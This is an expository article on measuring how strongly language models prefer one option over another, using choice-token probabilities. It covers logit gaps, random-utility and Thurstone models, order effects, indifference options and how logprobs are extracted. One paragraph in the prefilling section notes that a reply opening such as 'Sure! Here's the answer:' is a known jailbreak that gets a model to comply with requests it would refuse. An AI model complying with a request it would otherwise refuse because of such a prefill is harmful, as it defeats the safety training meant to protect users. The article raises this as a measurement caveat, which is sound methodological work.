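# Measuring the strength of a language model's preferences from choice-token probabilities, with and without an indifference option

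## Asking a language model which of two options it prefers

In a forced choice, a researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks the language model to reply with only one letter. The reply shows which option the model picks. The model also gives each letter a probability, which some researchers use to measure preference strength, meaning how much more the model values one option than the other.

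Suppose a model must choose between two investment portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 12% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and Option B has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average, so A is riskier. The prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "I choose Option", which the model completes with A or B. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models hundreds of questions in this form.

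Suppose one model gives the letter A, which stands for the riskier portfolio, a probability of 0.55, and another gives it 0.99. A table listing only the favoured option would show the same result for both. The second model's higher probability may reflect a much stronger preference for the riskier portfolio, a slight preference applied very consistently, or a bias towards the letter A regardless of which option it labels.

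### Scores, probabilities and temperature

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The ratio between the probabilities of A and B then depends only on the difference between their two logits:

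P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / T)

Here u_A and u_B are the logits of the two choice tokens, the single tokens the model uses to name its pick. T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often change. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the logits. This logarithm, the log-odds gap, is 0.2 for a model that splits its answers 0.55 to 0.45, and 4.6 for one that splits them 0.99 to 0.01.

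Temperature changes the probabilities but not the logits. At a temperature of 2, the model with the gap of 4.6 would choose A with a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.99. At a temperature of 0.5, the other model's probability would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, each model writes its higher-scoring letter every time, and the two become indistinguishable. Buchanan and Foster note that choices at this limit reveal only the ranking of the options, not the size of the gap.

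Economists use the same formula for human choices in random utility models, which assume that each option has a fixed value plus random noise and that people choose the option with the highest total. The shared formula is not enough reason to treat logits as values. The gap of 4.6 is 23 times the gap of 0.2, but the softmax function does not imply that the preference with the larger gap is 23 times as strong.

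### Rankings and distances

Two kinds of utility are at stake here, and a small example with invented numbers separates them. Two people put a value on the same three gifts:

| Gift | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A week's holiday | 10 | 10 |
| A day off | 9 | 1 |
| A coffee mug | 0 | 0 |

Both people rank the holiday above the day off and the day off above the mug. An ordinal utility represents only this ranking, so 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as either column. A cardinal utility also lets us compare differences. The difference between the mug and the day off is nine times the difference between the day off and the holiday for the first person, and one ninth of it for the second. The zero and unit are still arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Doubling every number in a column and adding five preserves the ratio of the differences, while squaring the numbers preserves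 the ranking but changes that ratio.

The distances matter when an option involves chance. If both people can choose between a certain day off and a coin toss between the holiday and the mug, and they weigh each outcome by its probability, the toss is worth 5 to each of them. The first person values the day off at 9 and takes it, while the second values it at 1 and takes the toss. Nobody could have predicted these choices from the ranking of the three gifts alone.

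A forced choice between two certain outcomes shows only which one is preferred. The hope is that the choice-token probabilities also show how strongly it is preferred. If they do, a language model with the first person's preferences should split its probability almost evenly between the holiday and the day off, but put nearly all of it on the day off when the alternative is the mug.

Whether a model's preferences form a ranking also needs testing. They do only if the model can compare every pair, ties included (completeness), and if, whenever it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it also ranks x at least as high as z (transitivity). Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, which of two moral violations was worse. They ran all five without their reasoning modes and read the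 probabilities from the first token of the answer. Each model answered twelve sets of pairs, sixty in all. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the majority choice in every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the choice that matched the ranking needed a probability of at least 0.9. DeepSeek passed the majority test in nine of its twelve sets and the stricter test in none. A model's answers can therefore fit a single ranking without being decisive on every pair, which recording only the winners would not show.

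### What a probability near one half can mean

A person who wavers between two options may be indifferent between them, find them incomparable, or be uncertain how they rank. They are indifferent if they value the options equally, as with two ten-euro notes. The options are incomparable if they have no ranking, not even equality. For example, someone may think that neither a life in music nor a life in medicine is better, but deny that the two are equally good. The person is uncertain if the options have a ranking but they don't know it, as with two sealed envelopes containing different amounts of money.

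These states can be told apart by what resolves them. An extra euro breaks a tie between equally good options, but an extra euro of salary does not decide between music and medicine. More information settles the choice between the envelopes but not the choice between the ten-euro notes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) allows for both indifference and pairs that an agent does not rank at all, called "preferential gaps".

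In a forced choice, a model must answer with the letter of one option even if it ranks the two equally or has no ranking at all. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this format collapses "preference strength, indifference, and uncertainty into a single outcome". The study gave 24 models two additional answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the second for cases in which the context would decide.

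The wording of the extra answers matters because a single neutral answer can mix up equal value and missing knowledge. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) has a cleaner design for a related task, in which a model reads a description of a user and reports that user's preference. The menu has one code for descriptions that say the user is indifferent and another for those that omit the preference. For choices between uncertain outcomes, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*) ask a model for both its decision and its probabilities over the unknown facts, then work out which costs would best explain the decision given those beliefs.

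### Swapping the two options

A model can also average one half because it favors a letter, whatever the options are. If the two portfolios are swapped so that the safer one is now labeled A, a model that chooses by content has to change its letter. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 both times, each portfolio gets 0.99 once and 0.01 once, which averages to one half.

An order effect is any change in the answer that comes from swapping the positions of the options. Mazeika and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They asked it to choose between $3,000 (A) and a car (B), and it answered A. When they swapped the options, it answered A again, so it chose the money the first time and the car the second. When they offered $10,000 instead, it chose the money in both orders.

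The size of the stakes makes a similar difference in the portfolio experiments. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven models with public weights, between 8 and 70 billion parameters in size, chose the same position in both orders:

- When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, this happened in none of 1,260 comparisons.
- When more return came at the price of more risk, it happened in 14%.
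- When the two portfolios were about equal in estimated utility, it happened in 42%.

Position therefore decided many of the close cases but none of the easy ones. In the Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters, the first option, labelled A, had an average advantage of about 1.4 logits. That is small compared with a gap of 4.6 logits but much larger than a gap of 0.2, so position alone could explain the answer of 0.55 in the opening example.

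Presentation order also affects rankings. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for thirty combinations of model and question block, and in 26 of them the ranking, or the pattern of failures to form one, changed with the order. In one block, Grok ranked a type of violation as the worst of seven under one order and the second least bad under the other.

Swapping two labelled options changes both their positions in the text and their letters, so the swap can reveal an order effect but can't show which change caused it. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a study of small language models, cites earlier experiments that traced the effect to the letters rather than the positions.

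### Why a ranking is not enough

Researchers accept these difficulties because many practical questions depend on the strength of a preference. A ranking can show that a correct dosage beats a wrong one and that good spelling beats bad spelling, but not which correction is worth more when an assistant can make only one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) addresses this problem for human preferences. Its dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for one model answer over another, and training on these amounts directed a model towards the improvements that mattered most. Researchers need similar information about a model's own preferences to learn how it would trade one value against another.

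Comparisons between models also need choices that involve a trade-off. Models that all prefer more return and less risk can still differ in how much risk they will accept for more return. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk, but the degree of aversion differed almost fourfold.

The same experiments show that raw probabilities can be very misleading for such a comparison. Buchanan and Foster fitted an equation for the value of a portfolio to each model. For the pair at the start of this section, the fitted values put A ahead of B by the equivalent of 3.2 percentage points of return in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 5.1 points in Gemma 4 (31 billion). Ignoring position effects, the corresponding probabilities of choosing A are 0.53 and 0.9995. The choice looks almost even in Llama and almost certain in Gemma, although the difference in value is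 only 1.6 times as large in Gemma. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the scale factor, the number of logits per unit of utility, which is about 38 times as large in Gemma.

Preference strength also matters in studies of what models favour. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* reports a test in which GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks, and between sequences of tasks, to produce a rating for each. It also cautions that the model may be answering as a persona would, a concern that applies to all work of this kind.

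Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that an agent is hard to trust if its choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next, however reasonable each choice looks. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version having more of what makes the statement attractive than the one before, and compared every version with the same alternatives in both orders. The share of comparisons a statement wins should never fall as it improves. These shares show whether each improvement made a difference, whereas a ranking would show only at which version the statement overtakes an alternative.

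### Three questions

A probability near 1 does not necessarily mean a strong preference. A person offered a choice between 100 and 101 dollars will take the 101 every time, though the difference in value is slight. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

Order effects should shrink when the model may answer that it is indifferent, if a model that always writes A does so because it has no other way to express a tie. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's answers about the car this way. Adding an answer can also change the result in other ways. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked about the value of lives in different countries, once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and once on a four-point scale without it. The four-point scale, which forced the model to take a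 side, produced a hierarchy of countries, and they concluded that the format had largely created the preferences it seemed to reveal.

The model's choices might support a cardinal utility scale, a ranking with no meaningful distances between options, or a ranking only where the options differ widely in utility.

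## How a probability becomes a utility difference

Turning choice-token probabilities into utilities requires a mathematical identity and a set of assumptions about the model. The identity holds for any language model that picks its tokens by softmax, but the assumptions may be false. Without them, the differences between the resulting numbers can't be interpreted as strengths of preference.

### From softmax to fixed values plus noise

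A computer can pick a token by drawing from the softmax probabilities. It can also add a separate random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. A given token is equally likely to be picked under either method if the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). At temperature T, the computer multiplies each random number by T before adding it. The second method is a random utility model with the logits as the fixed values. Buchanan and Foster note that it matches the conditional logit, a standard model of human choice that Daniel McFadden published in 1972.

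For two tokens the proof takes a few lines. Set T to 1 and let d stand for u_A − u_B. The total for A is higher whenever B's random number is smaller than A's random number plus d. If A's random number is x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over every possible x, with the Gumbel density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) as the weight, gives

P(A) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) (1 + e^(−d))) dx = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

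The substitution t = e^(−x) solves the integral. The result is the logistic curve, and its log-odds gap is exactly d.

Economists who study people see only their choices, so they assume a noise distribution to infer the values. In a language model, by contrast, the sampling software adds the noise, and anyone who can run the model's weights can read the logits before that happens. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster had to ask each question repeatedly and estimate the values from the answers, as they would with people.

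### What links the logits to utility

The next step is an assumption about what the logits represent. Buchanan and Foster write the logit of each token as

u_i = κV_i + ζ

Here V_i is the utility of the option that token i stands for, κ is the scale factor, and ζ is a level that all tokens in the same prompt share. Subtracting one logit from the other removes ζ, which leaves

log(P(A) / P(B)) = κ(V_A − V_B) / T

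A researcher who uses this equation to compare several pairs of options assumes the following:

- The logits reflect the options rather than their labels. If one position or letter has an advantage, this position premium has to be the same for every pair, so that a mirrored presentation can remove it.
- Each option keeps its utility whatever the alternative is. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third asset, worse than both others, could change the gap between the original two.
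- The logits rise in a straight line with utility, so that twice the utility difference produces twice the gap.
- The scale factor is the same for every pair.

The last assumption, that the scale factor is constant across prompts, matters most for preference strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a scale factor of 2 for sums of money and 0.5 for holidays. A log-odds gap of 2 then means a utility difference of one unit between two sums of money but four units between two holidays. The model would still favour the option with higher utility in every pair, so its ranking would not reveal the problem. Buchanan and Foster assume a constant factor, but the softmax function does not guarantee it.

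Their portfolio experiment shows how to estimate a scale factor when the options have known attributes. They assume the utility of a portfolio is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, β the degree of risk aversion, and R the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. The riskier portfolio in the opening example returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, so its R is 0.04 + 0.0144 = 0.0544. The safer one has an R of 0.0125. The riskier portfolio's utility minus the safer one's is therefore 0.07 − 0.0419β, so a model should prefer the riskier portfolio unless the model's β exceeds 1.67.

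For models with readable logits, Buchanan and Foster then regress the logit gap on the differences in μ and R across many such pairs. Their equation counts one unit of return as one unit of utility, so the coefficient on μ estimates κ. Dividing the coefficient on R by the coefficient on μ and reversing the sign gives β. The regression allows only one κ per model. If the true factor varied from pair to pair, the estimate would be a kind of average, and some of the variation would end up in the error term.

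### Why subtracting the probabilities does not work

A simpler measure of preference strength would be P(A) − P(B). On the logistic curve, however, each further unit of the log-odds gap adds less to this difference:

| Log-odds gap | P(A) | P(A) − P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

The first unit of log-odds adds 0.462 to the difference between the two choice probabilities, and the fifth adds only 0.023. The probability difference also can't exceed 1, while the log-odds gap has no upper limit. This means that probability differences can't always be added. If A leads B by 0.9 and B leads C by 0.9, A would have to lead C by 1.8.

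The log-odds gap magnifies small errors in the probability when one option is almost certain. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by less than a thousandth, but their gaps are 6.9 and 9.2. The problem is worst when the probability is estimated from sampled answers. With 100 answers, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 when the true probability is 0.55 and about 1.0 when it is 0.99.

### Adding up two steps

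If A is worth one unit more than B, and B one unit more than C, then A is worth two units more than C. If the scale factor is constant, the log-odds gaps should add up the same way. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.731, and B over C with the same probability. Each log-odds gap is 1, so the gap between A and C should be 2, and the model should choose A over C with probability 0.881. A probability of 0.80 or 0.95 would contradict the assumptions, even though the model would still rank the three options consistently.

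Testing this prediction requires separate prompts. When one prompt lists all three options, the gaps are differences between the same three logits, so they add up automatically.

The same prediction follows from a model that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which each option has a positive strength v and people choose A over B with probability v_A / (v_A + v_B). Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, show that this is the logistic model with the logarithm of v as the utility. Adding utility gaps therefore multiplies the odds. In the example, the odds are 2.72 to 1 for each step and 7.39 to 1 for both together, which again gives a probability of 0.881.

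Luce derived his rule from an axiom about choices from every possible menu, which few experiments can cover. As *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* explains, Luce and Patrick Suppes gave a version for pairs in 1965, the product rule. If P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B, the rule requires that

P(A,B) × P(B,C) × P(C,A) = P(B,A) × P(C,B) × P(A,C)

In the example, both sides equal 0.064.

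Language model researchers usually call Luce's formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on estimating the strengths from many comparisons. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used it to score texts. They asked Llama and Qwen models questions such as which of two campaign advertisements was more negative, presented the texts in different orders, and averaged the choice-token probabilities. The human scores they used as a reference also came from a Bradley-Terry fit, so agreement between the two sets of scores would be weak evidence that the logistic curve is right.

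Choices can also give a clear ranking without showing how far apart the options are in utility. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter describe a constant error model, in which a person picks the better option with the same probability however much better it is. Suppose that probability is 0.95 and the person ranks A above B and B above C. The log-odds are then 2.9 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C. If log-odds measured utility differences, the value for A over C would be the sum of the other two, about 5.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.997.

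### The choice of curve

The figure of 0.881 depends on the logistic curve, and other link functions give other answers. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used the normal curve. As Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, describes it, each specimen of handwriting makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. The observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment, with no option to call them equal. Thurstone named the spread of these impressions the "discriminal dispersion". If the impressions of two specimens vary independently, the distance between them is

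S_1 − S_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

where σ_1 and σ_2 are the dispersions and x_12 is the number of standard deviations that matches the share of choices for specimen 1. In the simplest version, Case V, all dispersions are equal and serve as the unit, so the distance is 1.414 times x_12. Three specimens then provide three observed shares for two unknown distances, which leaves one share to check the model against. This check is the additivity prediction for the normal curve.

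On that curve, a probability of 0.731 corresponds to 0.616 standard deviations. Two such steps make 1.232, so the probability of choosing A over C is 0.891 instead of 0.881. No experiment of ordinary size could detect such a small difference, but it grows quickly as the steps become more certain:

| Probability of each step | Chance of choosing C over A, logistic curve | Chance of choosing C over A, normal curve |
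|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.308 | 0.306 |
| 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.109 |
| 0.900 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0000016 |

If the model chooses A over B with probability 0.99 and B over C with probability 0.99, it should choose C over A about once in 10,000 trials on the logistic curve and about 1.6 times in a million on the normal curve.

The assumed curve also changes how strong a preference appears, so any claim about very strong preferences depends heavily on it. A probability of 0.9999 indicates a preference twice as strong as a probability of 0.99 on the logistic curve, but only 1.6 times as strong on the normal curve. For the two models in the opening example, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55, the ratio is 23 on the logistic curve and 18.5 on the normal curve.

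Softmax determines how a language model's logits become probabilities, but not whether those logits rise linearly with utility. Its logistic form therefore doesn't settle which curve relates utility differences to choice probabilities. If a model's utilities followed Thurstone's curve, a utility difference of 2.33 standard deviations would produce a logit gap of 4.6, and twice that difference would produce a gap of 13.3, rather than the 9.2 expected from a linear relationship.

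Pairwise choices can't identify the noise behind the logistic curve. Yellott (1977), in a paper comparing Luce's axiom with Thurstone's theory, proved that other kinds of noise give the same probabilities as Gumbel (double exponential) noise for two options, but that only Gumbel noise gives Luce's probabilities for three.

Human data offer a partial check on the logistic assumption. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports that the amounts people would pay for better answers cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and takes this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. The evidence is weak because the amounts come from many different pairs of answers, and their spread depends on which pairs the researchers selected. In a more direct comparison, a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained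 on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected because the first model was trained on the kind of quantity it had to predict.

### When some pairs are noisier than others

Thurstone also saw that a single curve is not enough if the amount of noise varies. Scales for handwriting and children's drawings assumed that differences are equal if people notice them equally often. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) showed that this holds only when the specimens are equally ambiguous.

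In his example, judges agree closely about specimen A, less about B and least about C. The standard deviation of their judgments is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. B lies above A by one standard deviation of the judgments of A, and C lies above B by one standard deviation of the judgments of B. The distance from B to C is therefore one and a half times the distance from A to B, yet 71% of judges prefer the higher specimen in both pairs. Equal distances can also produce unequal shares. If B and C are equally good but C is harder to judge, B might beat A in 90 or 95% of comparisons, while C beats A in only 70 or 80%.

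A scale factor that varies between pairs causes the same problem in a language model. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter discuss a general form of this idea, called the moderate utility model. In it, the probability of choosing i over j is F[(u(i) − u(j)) / d(i,j)], where F is the link function and d(i,j) measures a distance between the two options that sets the noise for that pair. Constant noise is the special case in which d is the same for all pairs. If researchers let d take any value for each pair, they could fit almost any probabilities that agree with the ranking. Thurstone had to assume a constant correlation between impressions for a similar reason. He had one equation for each pair of specimens, and each pair would otherwise have added its own unknown.

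### Distances without an assumed curve

From the early twentieth century, ordinalist economists held that choices reveal only a ranking. In the 1950s, several theorists asked when choice probabilities could also reveal distances, without assuming a particular curve. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function u by the requirement that, for any four options,

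P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

This definition uses only the order of the probabilities, so the link function may be logistic, normal or any other rising curve. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave three conditions that guarantee such a function. Davidson and Marschak state them as follows:

- If P(b,a) ≥ q ≥ P(c,a), there is an option d for which P(d,a) = q. The set of options therefore has no holes.
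- If P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). This is the quadruple condition.
- P(x,z) depends continuously on P(x,y) and P(y,z).

Under these conditions the utilities are cardinal, because only their zero and unit can be chosen freely. The quadruple condition comes from rearranging utility differences. If a − b is at least c − d, then a − c is at least b − d. Suppose a model chooses a over b with probability 0.80, c over d with 0.70, a over c with 0.60, and b over d with 0.65. No utilities can fit these choices under a single curve in which probability rises with utility difference.

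Davidson and Marschak tested a consequence that involves only three options. If a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c more than half the time, then P(a,c), the probability of choosing a over c, must be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. If those are both 0.731, any P(a,c) of 0.731 or more passes the test. A study can therefore support a utility function in this sense and still refute the logistic prediction of 0.881.

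Without the logistic curve, a short list of options determines utility differences only loosely. Suppose P(a,b) is 0.8, P(b,c) is 0.7 and P(a,c) is 0.9, and set the utility of a to 1 and of c to 0. The order of the probabilities implies only that the utility of b lies between 0 and 0.5, while the logistic curve places it near 0.38. Debreu's conditions remove this imprecision by requiring enough intermediate options. A study with a fixed list of outcomes instead gets part of its precision from the curve.

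Davidson and Marschak also had to exclude probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Otherwise, someone who always takes 6 cents over 5 and always takes $5,000 over nothing would have the same utility difference in both cases, a result they call "intuitively absurd". Softmax never produces an exact 0 or 1, but two choices can both have probabilities so close to 1 that the same problem arises.

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter show how an assumed curve can affect a substantive conclusion. They calculate the utilities that a risk-seeking buyer and a mildly risk-averse buyer assign to three prizes: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and a sure $25. Both buyers like the sure $25 best and the 10% chance least, and their preference strengths across the three pairs fall in the same order. An analyst who knows only that stronger preferences lead to more frequent choices can't tell the two buyers apart.

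The sizes of the utility differences do distinguish the two buyers. The risk-seeking buyer's preference for the 50% chance over the 10% chance is nine times as strong as their preference for the sure $25 over the 50% chance. For the risk-averse buyer, the two preferences are almost equally strong. A researcher who assumes a normal curve could estimate the buyer's attitude to risk from the choice probabilities, and with enough data could report a narrow confidence interval. That interval would account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. The same limitation applies to estimates of risk aversion in language models.

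Cavagnaro and Regenwetter recommend assuming only that stronger preferences produce higher choice probabilities, and checking which conclusions still hold. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) review Suppes's work on the subject and cautiously defend cardinal utility based on choices. On either view, the fact that a language model computes its probabilities with a softmax function does not prove that the logistic curve is the right way to convert them into utility differences.

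### The missing unit

Even if every assumption holds, including the logistic curve and the constant scale factor, the log-odds determine only the product of the scale factor and the utility difference. Multiplying all the utilities by ten and dividing the scale factor by ten leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every utility. Within one model, a researcher can say that the utility difference between A and B is twice the difference between C and D, but not how large either is in absolute terms.

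Comparing models requires an outside unit, because a larger gap may come mostly from a larger scale factor κ, as it did for Gemma and Llama. A researcher working from sampled answers can estimate only κ/T, where T is the temperature, and can't recover κ without knowing T.

Buchanan and Foster solve part of this problem by measuring utility in units of expected return. Their β is a ratio of two coefficients, so the scale factor cancels, and we can compare β to see which of two models would give up more return to avoid the same risk. We still can't tell from β whether a percentage point of return matters equally to both models.

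## Getting the choice probabilities out of a model

The equations for utility differences use the choice-token probabilities. A researcher can compute these probabilities exactly for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With a closed model, the researcher depends on what the provider returns.

### Reading the logits of an open-weight model

The labels should be single tokens, so that the model outputs its choice in one step. Buchanan and Foster used the capital letters A and B, which are single tokens in the vocabulary of every model they tested. They also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

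Next, the researcher prefills the answer by writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I choose Option", and the model continues as if it had generated them. Without these words, the reply might begin with "Sure" or "I", and the researcher could learn little about the choice from the probabilities of A and B at that point. The researcher then runs the model once on the whole text and records the logits for the next token.

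Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same letter, for example one with a leading space and one without. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of every token that matches the label, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. In Llama 3.1 this gave seven tokens for A and eight for B. The rule also counts the English article "a". An article is unlikely after "I choose Option", but without that prefill the rule could count the start of "A difficult decision" as a choice of option A.

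Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these probabilities after the prefill:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A with a leading space | 0.50 |
| A without a space | 0.08 |
| a | 0.02 |
| B with a leading space | 0.25 |
| B without a space | 0.03 |
| All other tokens | 0.12 |

The tokens for option A have a total probability of 0.60, and those for option B have a total of 0.28. The log-odds gap is log(0.60 / 0.28), or 0.76. Using only the two tokens with a leading space would give 0.69. The totals have to be sums of probabilities, because adding the logits would give a meaningless number. At temperature 1, the combined logit of a label is the logarithm of the sum of exp(u) over its tokens, where u is a token's logit.

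The remaining 0.12 of the probability is on tokens other than the two labels. Researchers usually renormalise by dividing each label's probability by the sum of both, which here gives A a probability of 0.60 / 0.88 = 0.68. Renormalising leaves the log-odds gap unchanged because it divides both probabilities by the same number.

### What renormalising hides

Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40, while another gives A 0.03, B 0.02 and the word "I" 0.95, as the start of "I can't choose between these". After renormalising over A and B, both models have a probability of 0.60 for A, even though the second would almost never choose either option.

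The probability outside the labels varies widely between models. Buchanan and Foster found less than 0.1% in the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models, about 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 24% in Llama 3.1 70B. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall figure of 0.56% for 189 models on benchmark questions, with an instruction designed to draw out a letter. Even with an average that low, a model could mostly decline to answer a few of the questions.

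Some of the probability outside the labels comes only from formatting. A model that often uses bold type, for example, may write an asterisk before the same letter. To identify these cases, a researcher can list the most likely tokens outside the labels and let the model finish the answer from each one. If the asterisk leads to A or B, its probability counts toward the labels, but the probability of "Neither" or "It depends" does not.

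Prefilling makes refusals harder to see. The technique used in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) comes from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Similarly, a model that would have declined to compare two lives may put 99.9% of its probability on A and B once its reply begins with "I choose Option". Comparing the answers with and without the prefill would show how much of the apparent willingness to choose comes from the prefill.

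Raising the share of probability on the labels doesn't guarantee a better measurement either. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) raised that share by listing the options in the prompt and adding a worked example. For some models, this left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

### First tokens and written answers

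Reading the first token made sense for early models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret, so researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead. Later models learned to reply in conversation, so their first token was often no longer the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option with the most likely first token differed from the option the model chose in its written answer. They asked six models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The two options differed in 66% of cases for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and in 13% for the one with 70 billion. Refusals explained much of the difference, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the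 questions. Stricter instructions to start with a letter reduced the mismatch in most models.

When the prompt included an example ending with "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without an example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options, so a researcher who looked only at first tokens would have mistaken the example's effect for a strong preference.

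Wang and colleagues had the models write their most likely token at every step, so random sampling can't explain these results. A mismatch can still arise if a token outside the labels is more likely than any label, which would show up in the outside share. It can also arise if the letter begins a sentence instead of giving an answer, as in Cappelletti and colleagues' example, "A possible answer could be C".

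They tested prefilling on eight open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and fourteen benchmarks, starting each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 points for Ministral 8B and 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Gemma 2 went from 34% to 72%. An ordinary instruction brought it to 70%, so most of this gain came from getting the format right, which did not require prefilling. On a set of moral decisions, prefilling lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 78% to 64%.

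Researchers can use the correct answers in these benchmarks to judge whether the first token or the written answer is more reliable. A preference question has no correct answer, so if the two disagree about the portfolios, researchers have no outside standard for deciding which one expresses the preference and can only report both.

Sampling also creates disagreement that doesn't come from a flaw in the method. If a model gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, its most likely token is A, but at temperature 1 it will write B 30% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines tests of how models use people's pronouns, derives a minimum rate for this disagreement from how much the most likely token dominates. In a study of preference strength, the less likely answers are part of the measurement.

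### What providers of closed models return

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, that returns the probabilities of a Gemini model's chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer reports in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer interface lacks this setting. Anthropic's interface returns no token probabilities, according to Buchanan and Foster.

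They say the same about OpenAI, but other evidence contradicts it. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, obtained the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens from GPT-4o, and the answer labels were consistently among them. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still lists GPT-4o. In a 2026 forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, although requests for several alternatives often failed. The calls they posted had reasoning switched off. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list when the request also enforced a fixed answer format.

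OpenAI's newest models appear to return no token probabilities. An error message quoted in the first thread reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, as of November 2026, states that users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. The guide does not directly state whether these four models return token probabilities.

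A short list of probabilities still limits how large the missing ones can be. If the provider returns only the chosen token's probability, and that token is A with 0.97, then B has at most 0.03 and the log-odds gap is at least about 3.5. If B is missing from a list of the 20 most likely tokens, its probability can't be higher than that of the last token listed. Fei and colleagues set the probabilities of missing options to zero, which is harmless for their fitting method but would make the log-odds gap infinite.

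### Estimating probabilities from repeated answers

Without token probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times, in a new session each time, and count the answers. To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster asked the closed models to choose between each pair of portfolios 20 times. They repeated menus of three up to 50 times. They left out answers that did not name an option, which hides refusals just as renormalising does. In their consistency tests, such answers were 3 to 4% of the two Claude models' answers.

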